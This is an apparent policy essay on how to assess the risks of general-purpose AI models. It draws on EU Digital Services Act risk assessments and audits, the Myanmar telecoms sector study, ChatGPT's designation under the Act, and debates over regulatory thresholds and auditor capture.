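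The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has published several technology assessments of generative AI, including one in April 2025 on environmental and human effects. The office lists policy options, including leaving things as they are, so its work is closer to a comparison of alternatives. It has a legal right to federal agencies' records but no general right to a private developer's. The office found that companies mostly did not report how much energy and water their models used, which made the effects hard to estimate.

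The closest precedent for assessing a whole sector comes from Myanmar. In 2014 the government let two foreign companies, Telenor and Ooredoo, build mobile networks in a country where few people had phones. Two human rights institutes had set up the Myanmar Centre for Responsible Business with money from donor governments, and in September 2015 the centre published an assessment of the information and communications technology sector. Its researchers interviewed companies, workers and villagers about issues ranging from digging cable trenches to surveillance and online hate speech.

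Someone assessing a single phone mast would have noticed the trenches, but the risk of hate speech was much easier to see across the whole sector, because it depended on cheap phones, new networks and Facebook all arriving within a few years. In 2017 the army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya Muslims out of Myanmar, after people had used Facebook to spread hatred of them. Facebook accepted in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people using its service to incite violence. The researchers had identified the danger two years before the expulsions, but no company had to respond to them. A better response from Facebook might not have stopped the army, but it would have removed one way of spreading the hatred.

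The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online services, adds the legal duty that was missing in Myanmar.

| Assessment | Who commissions it | What it covers | Data the assessors can demand | Decision it feeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Governments | Abilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to reduce the risks | None | None in particular |
| Accountability Office assessments | Usually Congress | One subject at a time, such as environmental effects | Federal agencies' records | Laws and budgets, if Congress wishes |
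| Myanmar sector study | A research centre with donor funding | A whole industry's effects on human rights | None | Company policies and telecoms rules |
| Digital Services Act assessments | The law requires each company to assess itself | Four groups of harm from one service | The company has its own data, and regulators can demand it | The service's design and rules |

### How the platform assessments work

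The duty applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. A company has to assess its service every year, and again before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks.

These companies also can't list everything people will do with their services, so the law has them start with harms. A company must consider illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public debate, and a last group that includes public health, children and mental well-being. It must then examine how its own design contributes to these harms, including its advertising, its moderation and its recommender systems, which choose what each user sees. For example, a video platform can study which kinds of video its recommender system spreads, even though it can't predict next year's videos.

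The yearly cycle goes roughly like this:

1. The company assesses the risks and takes measures to reduce them.
2. An outside auditor, whom the company chooses and pays, gives an opinion on each duty: positive, positive with comments, or negative.
3. The company adopts the auditor's recommendations or explains why it won't.
4. It sends the documents to the European Commission and publishes a version without confidential material.
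5. The Commission can ask for more, investigate, and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Approved researchers can also request internal data to study these risks, which gives outsiders a way to check the company's account.

### What reviewers found in the reports

ECNL's *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026) reviews three rounds of reports from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. ECNL, a non-profit group that works on civic freedoms, found that the reports had become easier to read but their content had not meaningfully improved. Each was more than 100 pages long, yet the companies did not explain how much risk they considered acceptable or how they had measured it. TikTok, for example, rated the remaining risk to fundamental rights as "medium" without saying which rights were most affected.

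When companies did give figures, these often measured something other than what was asked. X reported that users had appealed against about 2% of the labels it put on posts to limit their reach, and that 1% of those appeals had succeeded. It concluded that the labels were about 99% accurate. But nobody had rechecked the roughly 98% of labels that users did not appeal against, and X itself decided the appeals.

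TikTok reported that its automated moderation was more than 98% accurate. In the first half of 2025, it restored about 1.3 million items after about three million complaints, or 43%. ECNL criticises the company for not comparing the two figures. They don't necessarily conflict, because people mostly appeal when they think they have a good case. If TikTok had removed 100 million items, a 2% error rate would mean two million mistakes, which could include the 1.3 million restored items. If it had removed 30 million, the same rate would mean only 600,000 mistakes, so the two figures could not both apply to the same decisions. They may cover different decisions anyway, since people rather than automated systems may have removed some of the restored items. A risk report should explain this, and TikTok had the data to do so.

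Reviewers were most critical of how companies explained the causes of harm. *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by the European civil society organisations Liberties and EPD, examined what seven services had written about elections and public debate. The companies mainly blamed "bad actors", such as foreign governments spreading false stories, and said much less about whether their own recommender systems rewarded anger. LinkedIn considered its own design, but largely concluded that its professional character kept the risk down.

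The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* describes the same gap in the first round. TikTok cited a tool that lets users limit their screen time, but neither the company nor its auditor considered whether the tool worked. Documents from American lawsuits suggest that TikTok's staff expected it to have little effect on harmful use.

A model developer would be tempted to write the same kind of report. It could blame fraud on customers who break its terms and omit its own decision to accept anonymous accounts. Someone outside the company would have to insist that the report address the company's design choices.

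ECNL, Liberties and EPD campaign for stricter enforcement, and they saw only the public versions of the reports. The Commission may have received better evidence. Still, the three groups and the university researchers reached similar conclusions separately, and anyone can check whether a published report contains a threshold.

Regulators are partly at fault. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) notes that there was no official guidance on method, so every company in its sample, apart from Meta with its two services, reported risk in its own way. This makes it hard to compare services or add up their effects.

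National regulators and the Commission publish a yearly overview of all the platforms, which might have filled that gap. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*, the first edition drew on independent research as well as the companies' documents, and its findings included the effects of generative AI. But the regulators stated that they were not giving guidance or judging compliance. Liberties and EPD complain that the regulators also largely adopted the companies' view of who was to blame. A similar overview could cover the combined effects of many general-purpose models, but its writers would have to question what the developers told them.

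### An auditor that X replaced

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviews all 19 audits from the first cycle. Auditors mostly checked procedure, such as whether a company had a documented process and had linked each risk to some measure. When they wanted a company to be clearer about which new features needed an assessment, they recommended better internal policies and training, but did not say that any particular feature should have been assessed.

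Only X received negative opinions on its duties to assess and reduce risk. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, found that X had not properly examined how its recommender system, advertising and use of data contributed to the risks. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, partly because the Commission was already investigating X and might disagree with the firm. X then hired another firm, BDO, for the next audit.

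BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors, in many cases, to withhold an opinion on any duty the Commission is investigating, because the Commission may have evidence the auditor has not seen. BDO followed this advice. The concern is fair, but the public then gets no audit opinion on the services that worry regulators most.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers the next audit cycle for 23 services. On the duty to reduce risks, 30% of the opinions were positive, 43% were positive with comments and 9% were negative. In the other 17%, the auditors reached no conclusion. KPMG audits some of these companies, so it is not a neutral judge of the system, but its counts are useful. Across all the duties in the law, negative opinions fell from 11% to 6%, which may be because companies improved or because they learned what auditors want to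 see.

### Chatbots under the same law

In January 2026 the Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks of building Grok, a general-purpose chatbot, into its platform. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the spread of illegal content as one of those risks. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* adds that the investigators are checking whether X did the required assessment before launch.

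The newest reports discuss AI much more. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that most companies treated AI as an emerging threat in 2025 but now consider it under every kind of harm. Google added risks from people using AI to think about suicide and from unhealthy relationships with chatbots. X acknowledged that AI features make fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but wrote mostly about images made elsewhere.

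On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, its first such designation of an AI chatbot. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. The Commission designated Reddit and Roblox as platforms the same day, and the Act's strictest rules now cover 28 services, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026).

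It is not yet clear how much of ChatGPT OpenAI must assess. The company had reported 159.1 million EU users for the search function, more than three times the threshold, but many people chat with the model without searching the web. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) interprets the decision as covering only the part that retrieves information. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) suggests that the chat function could count as a "related system", which OpenAI would then have to assess too. It also argues that the duty could extend to the training data, because that data affects the answers to searches.

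On the narrow reading, OpenAI would have to study how ChatGPT selects news sources but perhaps not how it responds to a lonely teenager. The wider reading would produce something much closer to a strategic assessment of a model, but it would cover only OpenAI's own service, not the hospital tools and other products that companies build on its models.

### Four views on where to assess

Some people would assess and regulate only how models are used. IBM has long asked for rules on particular uses of AI rather than on the technology itself. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compares a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Nobody could sensibly certify the motor as safe for all three. Laws on medicine, lending and fraud already exist, and deployers know their own settings best.

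This works well when someone is accountable for how the model is used, but a fraudster won't fill in an assessment. It also means that hospitals using the same model each have to find the same fault themselves, and none of them can fix it.

Others would have the developer assess the model first. Anderljung and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that the most capable models need a risk assessment before release, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, misuse is hard to prevent afterwards, and models spread quickly. The AI Now Institute and a large group of researchers reached the same conclusion that year, but on the grounds that a developer's choices, such as its training data, affect every product built on the model, and small companies that build on it can't undo them. The developer's assessment would still miss effects that only deployers can see.

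The British government's 2023 white paper on AI preferred to rely on existing regulators, each applying shared principles in its own field. A medicines regulator, for example, already has inspectors, legal powers and people who understand drugs. Bommasani and colleagues suggest sending such regulators reports of harm from AI in their fields, and think they could often act under their existing powers. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, replied to the white paper that regulators cover some areas poorly, such as recruitment. A sector regulator may also be unable to make a foreign developer explain how it trained a model.

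The remaining option is to combine levels, as the EU's AI Act does to some extent. Mökander and colleagues proposed in *Auditing Large Language Models* (2023) that auditors examine the developer's management, the model and each application, and use the results from each level in the others. This is the most expensive arrangement, and it can fail as tiering did in Skive, where each assessor left the streams to the next. But it is the only one of the four options in which someone examines both the release of the weights and the ward where a nurse checks the summary. The disagreement is partly about which harms matter most. Someone worried mainly about unfair loan decisions can reasonably start with banks, but someone worried about biological weapons has to start with the model.

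### What should trigger an assessment?

Any rule for developers has to specify which of them it covers. Bommasani and colleagues compare four kinds of threshold:

| Threshold | Example | When the developer knows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the company | Number of staff | Before training | Small companies can build very influential models, as DeepSeek did |
| Cost of training | 10²⁵ computing operations, as in the EU's AI Act | Before training | Says little about how people will use the model |
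| Capability | Score on a test of finding software flaws | After training | Experts have to agree on the test |
| Reach | 45 million monthly users, as in the Digital Services Act | After release | Hard to count if anyone can download the weights |

They recommend choosing the threshold that best fits the rule's purpose: a test of dangerous abilities to prevent misuse, or the number of users to prevent wide disruption. They advise against using computing power alone, partly because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount. They would use it, if at all, as a simple first filter.

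Developers learn at different times whether they have crossed each threshold. They can't count a model's users before release or test the model before training, so each stage of assessment could have its own threshold. Planned computing power could trigger the short comparison before training, a high score on a dangerous task the fuller study before release, and a large number of users a yearly study afterwards.

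It also matters who checks whether a rule applies. New York City's law on hiring software leaves employers to decide whether it applies to them. When researchers checked 391 employers, they found published audits from only 18. The Commission designated ChatGPT after OpenAI declared that it had enough users. Companies have some freedom in how they count users, and a chatbot with 200 million users might fall below the threshold for search engines if only 40 million of them used it to search. Computing power is easier for others to verify, since data centre owners also know how much a customer has used.

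The EU's AI Act allows for some strategic assessment. The Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk on grounds that include its test results and its number of users. The law presumes that a model has a wide reach once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

### Objections and replies

An assessment may achieve little if the assessor has no power over the decision, as happened with the Myanmar study. A legal duty helps, but it can be slow to enforce. As of December 2025, two years after opening its investigation, the Commission had still not ruled on whether X had met its duties on systemic risk. Yet when TikTok launched a scheme in the EU that rewarded people for using its TikTok Lite app, without first doing the required assessment, it ended up withdrawing the scheme. Regulators did not need to prove that the scheme had harmed anyone, because it was easy to check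 that TikTok had skipped the assessment. A rule that developers must file an assessment before publishing a model's weights would be similarly easy to enforce, at least against companies within the regulator's reach.

Developers also object that an assessment would reveal trade secrets. Bommasani and colleagues reply that a company loses little by publishing what its competitors already know, and that it can give more sensitive details to the government alone, provided the government keeps them safe. They add that companies now disclose so little that they could say more about many subjects without losing anything. This is convincing for matters such as how often a model makes dangerous mistakes, but less so for training methods, which rivals could copy. The Digital Services Act lets companies remove confidential material from the public version of an assessment, while regulators see the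 full version. It also requires companies to keep the supporting documents for at least three years, so they can't easily rewrite their reasoning later.

The cost to small firms depends on the threshold for requiring an assessment. A full strategic assessment costing $600,000 would take 0.006% of a developer's revenue if it earns $10 billion a year, but 30% if it earns $2 million. A threshold based on user numbers spares most small companies, but not all organisations with modest budgets. Wikipedia, for example, is run by a charity and needs a yearly audit. KPMG found that Wikipedia received no negative opinions in the first audit cycle but had the highest share of them of any service in the next. That share is somewhat inflated, because Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law and KPMG counted it once for every duty in that article. For models, assessment by the developer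 may even save small firms money, since thousands of builders could use one set of results.

Capture is harder to answer. A developer knows more about its model than anyone else, and if it also hires the auditor, it can look for a lenient one. X's change of auditor suggests the risk is real. But of the 19 services in the first cycle, only X and AliExpress changed auditors for the second. Scott and Jahangir report that Pornhub's auditor, again FTI Consulting, has found it non-compliant on protecting children two years in a row. A regulator could reduce the risk by choosing the auditor itself and billing the developer, and by requiring an opinion even during an investigation. Access for independent researchers is another safeguard, because a company can't replace them when it dislikes their findings.

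Finally, developers may release models faster than anybody can write reports, and the record so far supports this objection. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and the duty to assess it will begin more than four years later. The first platforms had to assess their risks by August 2023, but the public did not see the reports until November 2024. With the same delay, OpenAI's first report would appear in about April 2028. The International AI Safety Report had a similar problem and added shorter updates between editions, starting in October 2025.

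Much of the delay comes from the publication schedule rather than the assessment work. Under the Digital Services Act, the public version can wait until the auditor has finished, which may take a year. A developer could publish its own assessment on the day it releases a model and add the auditor's opinion later. Rapidly updating a single assessment of the whole model series would also reduce the delay. The yearly report would then cover questions that no developer could answer in time for a release, such as what has happened to trainee accountants.
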